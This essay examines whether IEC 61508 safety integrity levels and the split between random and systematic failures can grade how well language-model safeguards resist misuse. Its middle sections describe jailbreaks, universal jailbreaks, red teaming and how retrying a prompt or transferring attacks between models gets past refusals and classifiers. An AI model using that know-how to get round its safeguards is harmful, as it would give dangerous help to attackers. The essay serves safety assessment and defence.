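# Can Functional Safety Integrity Levels Be Adapted to Misuse Resistance in Language Models?

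## How IEC 61508 grades safety and separates two kinds of failure

IEC 61508 is an international standard for protective systems that depend on electronics or software, such as the controller that shuts a valve before a vessel bursts. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued the first edition in 1998. The current text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has seven parts. There are narrower versions for process plants and machinery, and the railway and car industries have similar standards of their own. IEC 61508 is best known for its four safety integrity levels (SILs), which specify how dependable a protective function must be, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest).

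Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also build protective functions. These should stop a model from helping someone make a weapon or break into a bank, but people keep finding ways past them. One response is to demand that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) have no such gaps at all. Another would be to set a graded target that is stricter where the possible harm is worse, roughly as engineers do for valves and brakes. Whether the standard's grades can be applied to language models depends on what they measure, and most of all on how the standard treats parts that wear out compared with designs that were wrong from the start.

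### Safety functions

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when needed. An introductory report on the IEC 61508 series (IEC, 2005) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power before the motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings guards against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not have to respond to anything.

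The report also gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Operators lift the cover to clean the blade, so the designers fit an interlock that cuts the power and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might show that the cover must not rise more than 5 mm before the brake acts, and that the blade must stop within one second. Those two requirements describe the safety function. The SIL specifies how sure people need to be that the interlock will work. That depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or cut it off, and on whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

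A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from detection to action. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, divides a protective system into detectors, a logic solver (such as one or more computers) and the items that act, such as valves or brakes. All of them have to work for the function to be carried out. A sensor on its own therefore has no SIL; it can only be suitable for use in a function of a given level. Rausand adds that when one system performs several functions, the strictest level among them applies to the whole system unless the functions are sufficiently independent.

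### The four levels in numbers

There are two scales, because some protective systems sit idle for years and others work all the time. For a function that faces a demand no more than once a year, the measure is the average probability of failure on demand (PFD), meaning the chance that the function fails when a demand comes. For a function that faces demands more often, or that acts continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Rausand gives the bands, as do Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*:

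| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. The two columns correspond because a year has a little under 10,000 hours. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that at SIL 2, a low-demand function must fail less than once in 100 demands, and a high-demand function less than once in about 100 years. They describe SIL 1 and SIL 2 as typical of process shutdowns. SIL 3 is for last lines of defense, such as isolating an oil well, and SIL 4 is used in railway signaling.

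IEC 61508 does not apply if a single system can reduce the risk far enough by itself and needs less than SIL 1 to do so. At the top of the scale, nobody may claim fewer than 0.00001 failures per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a function that a single system performs. Even the strictest grade for a railway or a refinery therefore leaves some chance of failure. A note in the standard explains that these limits represent what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

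### From a hazard to a level

Suppose a storage tank's ordinary level control fails often enough that, without further protection, the tank would overflow once a year. The operator and the regulator can tolerate one overflow in 500 years, so the plant adds a separate trip system, in which a level sensor, a controller and a valve stop the inflow when the liquid gets too high. How reliable must the trip system be?

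Required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ demand frequency = (1/500 per year) ÷ (1 per year) = 0.002

The trip may fail on at most one demand in 500, so it must reduce risk by a factor of 500. PR electronics' *SIL Part 3*, a guide from a manufacturer of certified devices, assigns risk reduction factors above 100 and up to 1,000 to SIL 2, so the trip is a SIL 2 function.

The level is only a band, though, and the tank needs a particular place in it. A trip with a PFD just under 0.01 also qualifies as SIL 2, and it would let the tank overflow about once a century, five times too often. A careful specification therefore carries both the level and the figure of 0.002. The calculation also changes if something else stands in the way. If an operator who hears an alarm stops nine overflows in ten, and does so independently of the trip, then the trip needs a PFD of only 0.02 and drops to SIL 1. (The word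 "independently" is carrying a lot of weight there, and it will carry more when the layers are safeguards on a language model.)

Both inputs come from outside the standard. The demand frequency comes from experience with the plant, and the tolerable frequency is a social judgment. The standard's definitions describe tolerable risk as the risk people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The standard also does not specify which SIL a given application needs or prescribe a method for determining it. In Part 5, IEC offers several methods, including a quantitative one like the calculation above, risk graphs, layer of protection analysis and a severity matrix, and leaves the choice to the sector.

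### Wear and mistakes

The trip on the tank can fail in two different ways. The valve's spring can corrode until the valve no longer closes. Or the engineer who set up the controller may have entered the trip level in the wrong units, in which case the trip has never worked and a new controller with the same settings will not work either.

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, reproduces the 2010 definitions. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from degradation mechanisms in the hardware. A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it. According to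 the notes to the definition, ordinary repair will usually leave the cause in place, and an engineer can deliberately induce the failure by simulating its cause. The notes list human error in the safety specification, in the design and installation of hardware, and in software as typical causes.

"Random" has a narrower meaning in IEC 61508 than in statistics. Ladkin, a system safety specialist, points out that the word appears in the standard only in the phrase "random hardware failure", which he explains as "It means that your kit breaks." Any failure of a protective system that does not come from physical degradation is systematic, including a software bug that occurs unpredictably.

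Wear lends itself to arithmetic. A device contains many parts, each decaying at its own pace, and although nobody can say when a particular device will fail, a large population of them fails at a fairly steady rate. For the tank, let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that the system's own diagnostics miss, and let τ be the time between proof tests, in which a technician exercises the trip to reveal hidden faults. Just after a test, the chance that the trip is silently broken is close to zero. Just before the next test it has grown to roughly λτ. The average over the interval is about half of that:

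PFD ≈ λτ / 2

With λ at 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and a test every year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.00175, which meets the target of 0.002. If the plant extends the interval to two years, the PFD doubles to 0.0035, which misses the target but is still within the SIL 2 band.

No similar calculation works for the wrong units, because a typing mistake has no failure rate λ. The chance that the mistake exists depends on the people who did the work and the checks they went through, and once it exists, the trip fails on every demand affected by it. According to the notes to the definitions, engineers can predict failure rates from random hardware failures "with reasonable accuracy", but they cannot do so for systematic failures, because "the events leading to them cannot easily be predicted".

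According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, the committee had a further reason not to count systematic failures. Its members assumed that a change of design or procedure would remove the fault for good. exida thinks this is too optimistic because fixes do not always work. It adds that the circumstances that trigger a systematic fault often seem to occur at random, and that the same probabilistic analysis can model them. The paper also describes companies that classify most of their field failures as systematic, which makes the remaining failure rate look better than it is. It recommends counting every failure and then asking whether anybody could practically prevent it in future.

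That objection has some force, especially where operating conditions stay the same from year to year. It is weaker where conditions shift, because a count of systematic failures measures how often those conditions trigger the fault, and that can change suddenly even if the equipment doesn't. People have long disputed whether test data can support a number for software at all.

### How the standard controls what it does not count

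IEC 61508 uses rules about how people work in place of a probability. Its safety lifecycle runs from the first concept through hazard analysis, requirements, design, installation and validation to operation, modification and scrapping, and each phase has objectives and required documents. For software, Lundteigen and Rausand list items such as formal or semi-formal specification methods, modular design, the choice of programming language, and several kinds of testing. According to PR electronics, the standard's tables show whether each technique is mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended at a given SIL.

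The result is a grade called systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. It represents confidence that an element (a sensor, a controller, a piece of software) is free enough of systematic faults to serve at the matching SIL if the user follows its safety manual. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls it a "non-numerical quality". A SIL 3 function can use an SC 3 element but not an SC 2 element on its own. Broadly, developers can claim a higher capability if they used more of the listed techniques.

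Ladkin accepts the general idea, since code from a team that properly used rigorous languages and verified compilers deserves more trust than code from an unsupervised contractor. But he finds the execution "check-boxy", because an assessor records whether the team used formal methods but doesn't ask how or why. Other critics doubt the levels themselves.

The introduction to Part 1 of IEC 61508 acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still allows a claim that a safety function has achieved its target failure measure if the function has met all the requirements of the standard. A SIL 3 function is therefore assigned a figure of less than one failure in a thousand demands. A calculation supports that figure for the parts that wear out, but for the software the only support is a record that the developers followed the prescribed practices.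 Accepting that record as sufficient is a convention, which practitioners have evidently found workable. Anyone who applied SILs to a product made almost entirely of software would be relying mostly on that convention.

### Three conditions for one claim

PR electronics lists three criteria that a safety function must meet before anyone can claim a SIL for it: random hardware integrity, architectural constraints and systematic capability.

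The hardware number is the PFD of 0.00175 from the calculation above, taken over sensor, controller and valve together. It passes.

Architectural constraints limit the level on the basis of redundancy and self-diagnosis, whatever the calculated number. Two quantities matter. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults a subsystem can suffer and still do its job: zero for a single valve, one for a pair of valves either of which is enough. The safe failure fraction is the share of random failures that either leave the plant safe or show up in diagnostics:

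SFF = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) ÷ (all safe and dangerous failures)

For complex subsystems, a category into which a programmable controller would normally fall, Rausand gives these ceilings:

| Safe failure fraction | No fault tolerance | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
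| 90% to 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

If the tank's controller has a safe failure fraction of 85% and no backup, the trip can be rated no higher than SIL 1, even though its PFD is good enough for SIL 2. To reach SIL 2, the designers can add a second controller or improve the diagnostics until the fraction passes 90%. In effect the table is a check on optimistic failure data, because an underestimated λ cannot raise the rating above the level that the layout supports.

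The remaining condition is systematic capability, for which the controller and its software need SC 2. If the software has only SC 1, the function is limited to SIL 1, however good the hardware is. The standard has rules for combining elements to reach a higher capability than either has alone, which matter for layered safeguards. Lundteigen and Rausand divide the requirements slightly differently, into hardware, software and systematic integrity, and compare them to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. They add that a reliability target alone would not have been enough, because measures such as the PFD mainly cover hardware, which may be the smallest concern in a system full of software.

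A SIL claim can also become outdated. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the SIL that the risk analysis requires, the SIL that designers claim before installation, and the SIL that the system achieves according to operating experience and failure reports. The achieved SIL may differ from the other two.

### Misuse and malevolent action

Everything so far assumes that nobody wants the tank to overflow. The standard does deal with people who do, though briefly.

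The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses. Under clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1, the hazard analysis must cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse and malevolent or unauthorised action". IEC defines foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that may result from readily predictable human behavior, such as wedging a guard open to save time. Malevolent action is deliberate. If the hazard analysis finds that such action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, the clause calls for a security threat analysis. If that analysis finds threats, a vulnerability analysis should follow under clause 7.5.2.2 to specify security requirements.

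Both follow-up clauses use "should", which in a standard is advice; an obligation would use "shall". Part 1 requires analysts to consider malevolent actions, but its scope excludes the precautions that might keep unauthorized people from damaging a safety system, along with any requirements for security policies. For those it refers readers to other standards, chiefly the IEC 62443 series. The chapter concludes that IEC 61508 requires no specific action to improve security. By contrast, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the version for process plants, requires a security risk assessment and a design that is resilient to the risks identified.

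The chapter also describes how an intruder can undermine a safety argument by creating a hazard directly, disabling the safety function, or making a hazard more frequent. For the tank, the third is the damaging one. The required PFD of 0.002 assumed one demand a year, based on experience. If somebody forces the level up every day, the same trip faces 365 demands a year. Even in perfect condition, at a PFD of 0.002 it would let the tank overflow about every sixteen months. Its SIL 2 certificate would still be accurate, but the assumption of one demand a year behind it would no longer hold.

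Malevolent use of a public chatbot is plainly foreseeable, so an analyst who applied clause 7.4.2.3 to one would reach the security threat analysis. The clause would refer the analyst to another family of standards. No part of the SIL scheme grades how well a function resists a person trying to defeat it.

### The edition in force

The second edition of IEC 61508, published in April 2010, was still in force in mid-November 2026 (IEC, 2026). IEC closed voting on Part 1 of the third edition on November 13. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

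The new edition will change little on malevolent action. Its published scope still requires the hazard and risk analysis to consider such action, and disclaims any further requirements. The revised scope also adds a clarification on AI. In a draft marked as subject to change, IEC (2025) sorted AI software into three technology classes. The draft covers class I as it stands and class II with additional requirements from a companion specification. Class III appears only in a note, which says that integrity levels can still apply to the hardware the software runs on. Class III is roughly for AI that nobody yet knows how to make meet functional safety requirements, and a large language model would very probably fall into it.

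### Jailbreaks and the safeguards around a model

Some of what a large language model learns from its training text would be useful to a poisoner or a burglar. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving dangerous help. A deployed model usually has several. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate and often smaller models, screen what the user sends and what the model is about to answer, and can block either. The company may also monitor accounts for patterns of abuse and ban the people responsible, or limit the riskiest abilities to customers whose identity it has checked. Most of these safeguards work only while the model runs on machines that the developer or a partner controls. Someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the classifiers and train it to stop refusing.

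In IEC 61508 terms, one safety function might be to withhold help whenever a user asks how to make a nerve agent. The request would be the demand, the classifier would be the detector, the rule for acting on its score would be the logic, and the block would be the valve. A popular model gets such requests far more than once a year, so the safety function would belong in the hourly column of the table.

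A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Jailbreaks vary widely in how useful they are to the person using them. One may work on a single question and fail on the next. It may get past the refusal training but not a classifier, or it may produce an answer too vague or too wrong to use. Because models normally pick their words with some randomness, the same input can also draw a refusal on one attempt and an answer on another.

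To find these gaps before others do, developers and governments use red teams, which are people or programs authorized to attack the safeguards and report how far they got. Red teams look above all for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so that an attacker doesn't need a new technique for each request. Studies differ on how many of those requests a technique must unlock to count as universal.

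## The case that jailbreaks are systematic failures

On one view, a language model with a jailbreak resembles the tank controller with its trip level in the wrong units, because the fault is present from the first day and in every copy. If so, the formulas for wear in IEC 61508 are of little use to AI developers, and the part worth adapting is the requirement for more rigorous processes at higher integrity levels.

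### From wear to design

A language model does not wear out. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, and an intact copy behaves the same way after a year as on the day of release. The computers that run it do break. A memory fault might take down the server that hosts a classifier, which would be an ordinary random hardware failure. Whether the service then stops or keeps answering without the classifier depends on its design.

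The weakness behind a jailbreak comes from training, classifier design or a gap in the specification. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced it to two features of training: safety competes with the other goals developers train for, and safety training is narrower than the model's general training. They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, on 32 harmful requests from the developers' red-team work. Their attacks succeeded on all 32, even though similar examples had informed the models' safety training.

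A fault in a model's weights is present in every copy, so a second copy of a classifier will generally let through whatever the first one let through. A second valve helps more, even if it comes from the same batch, because the two corrode at different rates. Safety engineers call shared failures like the classifiers' common mode failures, and McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest using the concept to judge how strong a model's guardrails are. Some jailbreak techniques also transfer from one model to another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the report on a test suite for jailbreak resistance, cites early studies that observed this transfer and describes what they found as systematic failures of alignment.

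Jailbreaks also fit the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure, which is one whose cause can be eliminated only by a modification, such as a change to the design or operating procedures. Restarting the server does not fix a jailbreak. The developer has to retrain the model, alter the classifier or change the rules about who gets access.

IEC 61508 counts every failure that is not a random hardware failure as systematic, so a jailbreak, which involves no physical degradation, is systematic by definition. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also classifies software failures in general as systematic, such as two parts of a program wrongly accessing the same variable at the same time. It argues that measuring software through random failures is technically infeasible, and also unhelpful because it does not uncover the design problems that cause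 the failures. It adds that machine learning models have these difficulties and others of their own.

A failure can be systematic even if somebody causes it on purpose, because the definition in IEC 61508 concerns the cause inside the system and doesn't specify who triggers the failure. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, follows the usual division of labor and leaves deliberate failures to "our cyber security colleagues". But a tester can also reproduce a systematic failure by deliberately setting up the right conditions. An attacker does the same thing with worse intentions, and in both cases the fault was already in the system.

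Jailbreaks therefore count as systematic failures, but this does not guarantee that methods developed for typing mistakes will work on them. "Systematic" is a residual category that includes both because neither results from physical wear. The classification does rule out failure calculations based on wear. The boundary is also partly one committee's convention. Ladkin points out that the IEC's general vocabulary, which a different committee maintains, defines systematic failure in a way that conflicts with IEC 61508.

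### The same prompt, refused and then answered

Jailbreaks can look like random failures because the same jailbreak may fail one day and work the next, whereas a level trip set in the wrong units fails every time the liquid rises.

A jailbreak might count as a random failure under another standard, ISO 12489. Analog Devices quotes the standard, in which a systematic failure "consistently occurs under particular conditions", while a random failure may depend on the demand and may have a predictable probability per demand. A prompt that succeeds on one attempt in twenty fits the description of a random failure fairly well.

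The same post draws a parallel with a camera that measures distance. Suppose its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and the designers allow a margin of five standard deviations, or 50 mm. A reading will still occasionally fall outside the margin, and an engineer can calculate how often. Although this seems a clear case of a random failure, it is close to the definition of a systematic fault, because a different design choice would have almost eliminated it. If the designers had bought a sensor with a scatter of 5 mm, the same margin would have been ten standard deviations.

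Sampling in a language model works similarly. The weights and the prompt determine the probability of a dangerous answer, and sampling determines only which attempts produce one. Developers can turn off the randomness so that the model always picks the most likely next word. Wei and colleagues ran their main tests this way, and the attacks worked. When they turned the randomness back on as a check, the best attacks remained effective. Chance can therefore affect when a jailbreak succeeds, but it isn't the reason the model is vulnerable.

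An attacker can also simply ask again. If a prompt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Even if a safeguard rarely fails on a single attempt, someone who keeps trying for an afternoon is almost certain to get past it, unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

None of this stops engineers from attaching a probability to a systematic fault. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does so for an emergency braking system in which a learned component looks for a certain sign in images. The component is deterministic, so for any given image it is always right or always wrong. The analysis nevertheless treats a missed sign as a random failure with a constant probability, defined as the long-run share of wrong responses to images drawn at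 random. All the randomness is in the images. That is reasonable for a vehicle, because road signs don't study the detector. It is much less reasonable for a chatbot under attack, where somebody chooses the inputs because they fail. (Whether success rates under attack hold steady anyway is a factual question, and a separate one.)

### No line of code to correct

An engineer who finds the wrong units in a field can correct them, and a second engineer can check the new value. A jailbreak can't be fixed this way because the behavior comes from billions of weights together, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which ones to change.

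The definition doesn't require the fault to have a location, though. A change to the manufacturing process counts, and retraining is such a change. But the evidence that retraining worked is weaker, because developers can replay the known attack and try variations on it but have no corrected part to inspect.

This matters because the standard's methods assume that people can understand and check what they built. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the software tables in Part 3 of IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above. Its reasons are that AI may make several properties harder to achieve, including freedom from built-in design faults, predictable behavior, and a design that people can understand, verify and test. Language models have trouble with all of these. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, reaches a similar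 view in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), which finds that AI development methods differ so much from those in conventional standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments to close the gap.

### Fixes that bring new faults

Retraining can also remove one weakness and add another. Conventional software has this problem too, and exida's complaint that fixes do not always work was about ordinary equipment. But in a well-structured program, an engineer can often show that a change to the alarm display cannot affect the valve. Retraining may change the model's behavior anywhere, so engineers cannot limit retesting to one part. Changes to a separate classifier are easier to contain, which is a decent argument for putting the most critical blocks there.

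Wei and colleagues argued that jailbreaks may be inherent to the safety training methods of the time, and that making models larger would not resolve the conflict between goals. Both developers had updated their models against jailbreaks since release, but the models were still vulnerable. If no practical modification eliminates the cause, it is unclear in what sense a modification can eliminate the failure.

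A developer can always remove a jailbreak, if only by withdrawing the model or making it useless for chemistry. Analog Devices suggests that "random" failures may just be those whose removal would take an unpalatable design change, such as moving production to a more expensive factory. Whether or not that works as a definition, the systematic label is most useful when there is a fix people will accept. Individual jailbreaks often have one, since developers can train against them or add a filter. The 2023 evidence suggested that jailbreaks as a class do not, so anyone relying on finding and removing faults one at a time would have to expect more of them.

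### What the standard prescribes

Part 3 of IEC 61508 applies the standard's rules about working practices to software. According to IEC's summary (2010), developers must specify the software's safety functions and the systematic capability it needs. Part 3 also sets requirements for support tools, the software that people use to build or configure the safety system.

The technique tables get stricter as the level rises. An early draft of the standard, for example, highly recommended formal proofs for SIL 4 software, according to *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, an old University of British Columbia lecture slide. Omron, a maker of automation equipment, explains that no particular technique is mandatory in several tables in Part 2, which covers hardware, but developers who skip one that is highly recommended for their level must write down why. Any technique they do use must be as effective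 as the table specifies.

Assessors then go through the record. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a checklist with columns for the item under evaluation, the relevant clause, the supporting documents and the assessor's comments. One of its first items is a plan for buying, developing, integrating, verifying, validating and modifying the software, with a strategy that reflects the SIL. More generally, McDermid and colleagues note that developers do much of the analysis themselves under independent scrutiny, and that the scrutiny is usually more independent when the potential for harm is greater.

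Most of these practices have a fairly obvious counterpart for a model's safeguards:

| Practice for safety software | Counterpart for safeguards | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Specify each safety function | State in writing which help the system must block, and how dangerous each kind is | Harmful requests overlap with legitimate ones |
| Choose techniques from tables graded by SIL | Choose training, filtering and testing practices from a graded list | Developers have no agreed list |
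| Control the tools that build the software | Control training data, training code and automated graders | Small changes in data can have effects that nobody predicted |
| Submit to independent assessment | Bring in red teams and reviewers from outside the product team, or outside the company at higher levels | Skill at attacking matters as much as independence |
| Analyze and retest each change | Run regression tests after every update | Retraining can alter behavior anywhere |
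| Follow procedures for operation and modification | Monitor use, respond to incidents and repair the safeguards | Developers cannot recall downloaded weights |

The written requirement deserves more care than it usually gets. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, contains objectives, rules and default behaviors. McDermid and colleagues describe it as mainly a guide for developers, and the rules they mention include protecting people's privacy and respecting creators' rights. These rules are sensible, but an assessor could not test them the way one can test whether a machine's cover rises more than 5 mm before the brake acts. A safety requirement for a chatbot would have to name a kind of help, such as a workable route to a nerve agent, and state how much partial help counts as a failure. Without that, two red teams can correctly report different results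 for the same model.

Regression tests have the most concrete counterpart. The MLCommons program began with a paired method, which compares a system's safety under ordinary conditions with its safety under jailbreak attack and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* presents the program as a tool for evaluating robustness, but a developer could use the same pairing to check an update. In an invented example, a model gives dangerous help on 2% of plain harmful requests and on 10% of the same requests under attack. After an update, the figures are 1% and 14%. Testing only the plain requests would show an improvement, but the paired test would show that the gap had grown from 8 points to 13.

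Testing of this kind has to happen often. According to McDermid and colleagues, traditional safety work scrutinizes the decision to deploy more closely than later updates, whereas frontier developers change their models quickly and users can adapt them further. Updates to these models need close scrutiny because any retraining can reopen an old fault. IET recommends configuration management, which means tracking exactly which version of everything is in use, across the whole lifecycle, including data, algorithm development and third-party code. With that record, a team that finds a new jailbreak can work out which update introduced it.

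Every hosted copy of a model shares the same fault, so one repair fixes it for every user at once, whereas a plant operator with a bad batch of valves has to send someone to each site. A quick response also matters because anyone who learns a working technique can use it on any copy until the repair is deployed.

### Who gets which level

A graded scheme also needs a rule for assigning the grades, and the standard's approach carries over fairly easily. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) observes that a hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box. The required level depends on what happens if the system behaves wrongly, so the same methods can set a SIL whether the system contains relays or a neural network.

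Some schemes set how rigorously software must be developed without assigning it a failure rate. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E combines the severity of a hazard with the software's degree of control over it, which ranges from full autonomy to merely influencing a human decision. Each value of the resulting criticality index comes with a set of tasks that developers must complete. A similar scheme could work for safeguards. It would rate a model that only answers questions about pathogens as less critical than one that can also order materials and operate laboratory equipment.

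Diemert, Millet and colleagues (2023) proposed integrity levels for AI itself in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop paper at the computer safety conference SAFECOMP. Frontier developers have meanwhile defined levels of their own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) names Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels as potential analogues of the SIL. A Critical Capability Level is a threshold at which a model may pose heightened risk without further mitigation, for instance because it would let a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The analogy needs some care because this level describes how dangerous the model could be, which belongs to the hazard analysis, while a SIL describes how dependable the protection must be.

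The nearer equivalent is the list of deployment controls that went with Google DeepMind's thresholds. In the version that McDermid and colleagues summarize, which the company aimed to implement by early 2025, there were four steps:

- At level 0, the developer fine-tunes the model for safety and uses filters.
- Level 1 calls for the full set of safeguards then usual in the industry, with periodic red teaming to check that they are adequate.
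- Level 2 adds a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that incidents will stay below a prescribed number. A red team has to validate it before deployment.
- Level 3 means preventing access to the dangerous capability altogether, which the company called an open research problem.

This is a scale of increasing rigor, and its second-highest level closely resembles a SIL requirement, with a target, an argument and a check before use. The scale is much less detailed than Part 3, with one line where the standard has tables. Its top level is also a goal that nobody yet knew how to reach, whereas engineers know how to build a SIL 4 railway signal, even though it is expensive.

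### Does rigor lower the failure rate?

The main objection is that a rigorous development process is a poor proxy for how well a model resists misuse. A team can follow every recommended practice and still release a model that a determined amateur can jailbreak in an hour. If rigor doesn't reliably reduce failures, a high grade will mostly give people false confidence.

In conventional software, the best support for the process approach is its record, but that support is modest. McDermid and colleagues judge that developers' analysis, combined with independent scrutiny and a safety case, has worked well in aerospace, healthcare and other fields, including through large changes of technology. They are experienced safety engineers, so their judgment carries some weight. But it concerns the entire regime, which in aviation also includes cautious design, trained operators and decades of accident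 investigation. It can't show how much of the safety came from the software practices, still less that SIL 3 practices produce ten times fewer failures than SIL 2 practices.

There are specific reasons to doubt that tenfold step. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) points out that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday techniques do not scale in rigor to match. Doubling the amount of ordinary testing produces more of the same kind of evidence. The strongest technique in the conventional tables is formal proof, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says formal methods will probably struggle with general-purpose neural networks, since people have long doubted that they are practical even for much simpler software. The techniques for the highest integrity levels, where rigor is supposed to add the most confidence, are therefore the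 ones that transfer worst.

OpenAI reported that, after extensive safety work, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues cite this figure, yet their own attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests they tried. Safety work greatly reduced how often the model helped people who asked plainly, but it did little against people who knew how to attack it, and misuse resistance is about stopping those people.

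Both results are from 2023, and later models did better. McDermid and colleagues mention OpenAI's finding that o1 did much better on jailbreak evaluations than the earlier GPT-4o. But OpenAI had trained o1 to reason step by step before answering, so the gain may come more from a new technique than from applying old ones more rigorously. IEC 61508 can tie rigor to specific techniques because engineers have had decades to assess the ones in its tables. The useful techniques for language models are still changing, and a table written in 2023 would have required a good deal of work that stopped few attackers.

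*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses the hope that rigorous engineering will make jailbreaks so rare that people no longer expect them. That aim is reasonable, but a rule that gave credit for process would require knowing how far each practice moves a system toward it.

This weakens process grades much more as support for a failure rate than as a record of what a developer did. A grade like SC 2 could still record that a developer wrote down what the safeguards must block, let outsiders attack them and retested after each update. A developer who did none of that would have little basis for confidence in the safeguards, whatever the failure rate turned out to be. But the evidence can't support the next step in IEC 61508, where a good process record allows the software to be used in a system claimed to fail less than once in a thousand demands.

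Developers could collect some of the missing evidence by changing one practice, such as who does the red teaming, and comparing the resulting safeguards against the same set of attacks. They would have to repeat the comparison with new attacks, since a team can learn to pass any fixed set. This would produce a failure rate under stated conditions, which is the kind of number that classifying jailbreaks as systematic failures was supposed to make unnecessary.

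## The case for a numerical failure target

A process grade doesn't show how often the safeguards fail, which is what a regulator or a worried member of the public is most likely to ask. Bev Littlewood, who has worked on software reliability for decades, made this complaint on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a message quoted by Jensen (2015) in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. He wrote that he might accept that somebody was a good engineer at a good company using the best practices, and still not know how reliable the system was or whether it was safe enough.

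In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a talk on joint work with Littlewood, Ladkin (2016) asks the audience to imagine two versions of a lift ride in a mine shaft. Most people would choose the first, in which the engineer says the safety software has run for fifteen years without failing. In the second, the old software had the same record but lacked the documents that IEC 61508 requires, so the engineers rewrote all of it, and this is the first trip with the new, perfectly documented software.

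Littlewood had been arguing for thirty years against the usual objection that software faults are systematic and so have no failure rate to measure.

### Fixed faults and unpredictable inputs

*Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) says that the word "systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures will occur. Nobody knows exactly which inputs the software will receive or which untried inputs would make it fail, so its failures are unpredictable to an outside observer. The paper concludes that a reliability target makes as much sense for software as for hardware.

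*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) explains the idea with an urn of black and white balls. Each ball stands for an input, and inputs that come up more often in use get more balls. A ball is black if the program fails on that input. The balls never change color, but someone drawing at random can't predict the color of the next one. If 1% of the balls are black, the program fails on about 1% of draws.

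The probability of failure on demand (PFD) for software is then an average over the inputs it actually receives:

PFD = sum over all inputs x of (share of demands that are x) × (chance of failure on x)

The chance of failure on any one input is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic program, but it can be anything in between for a language model. Ladkin thinks the urn model can be extended to programs with random steps, but warns that tracing every branch soon becomes impractical. A tester who only counts bad answers doesn't need to trace the branches.

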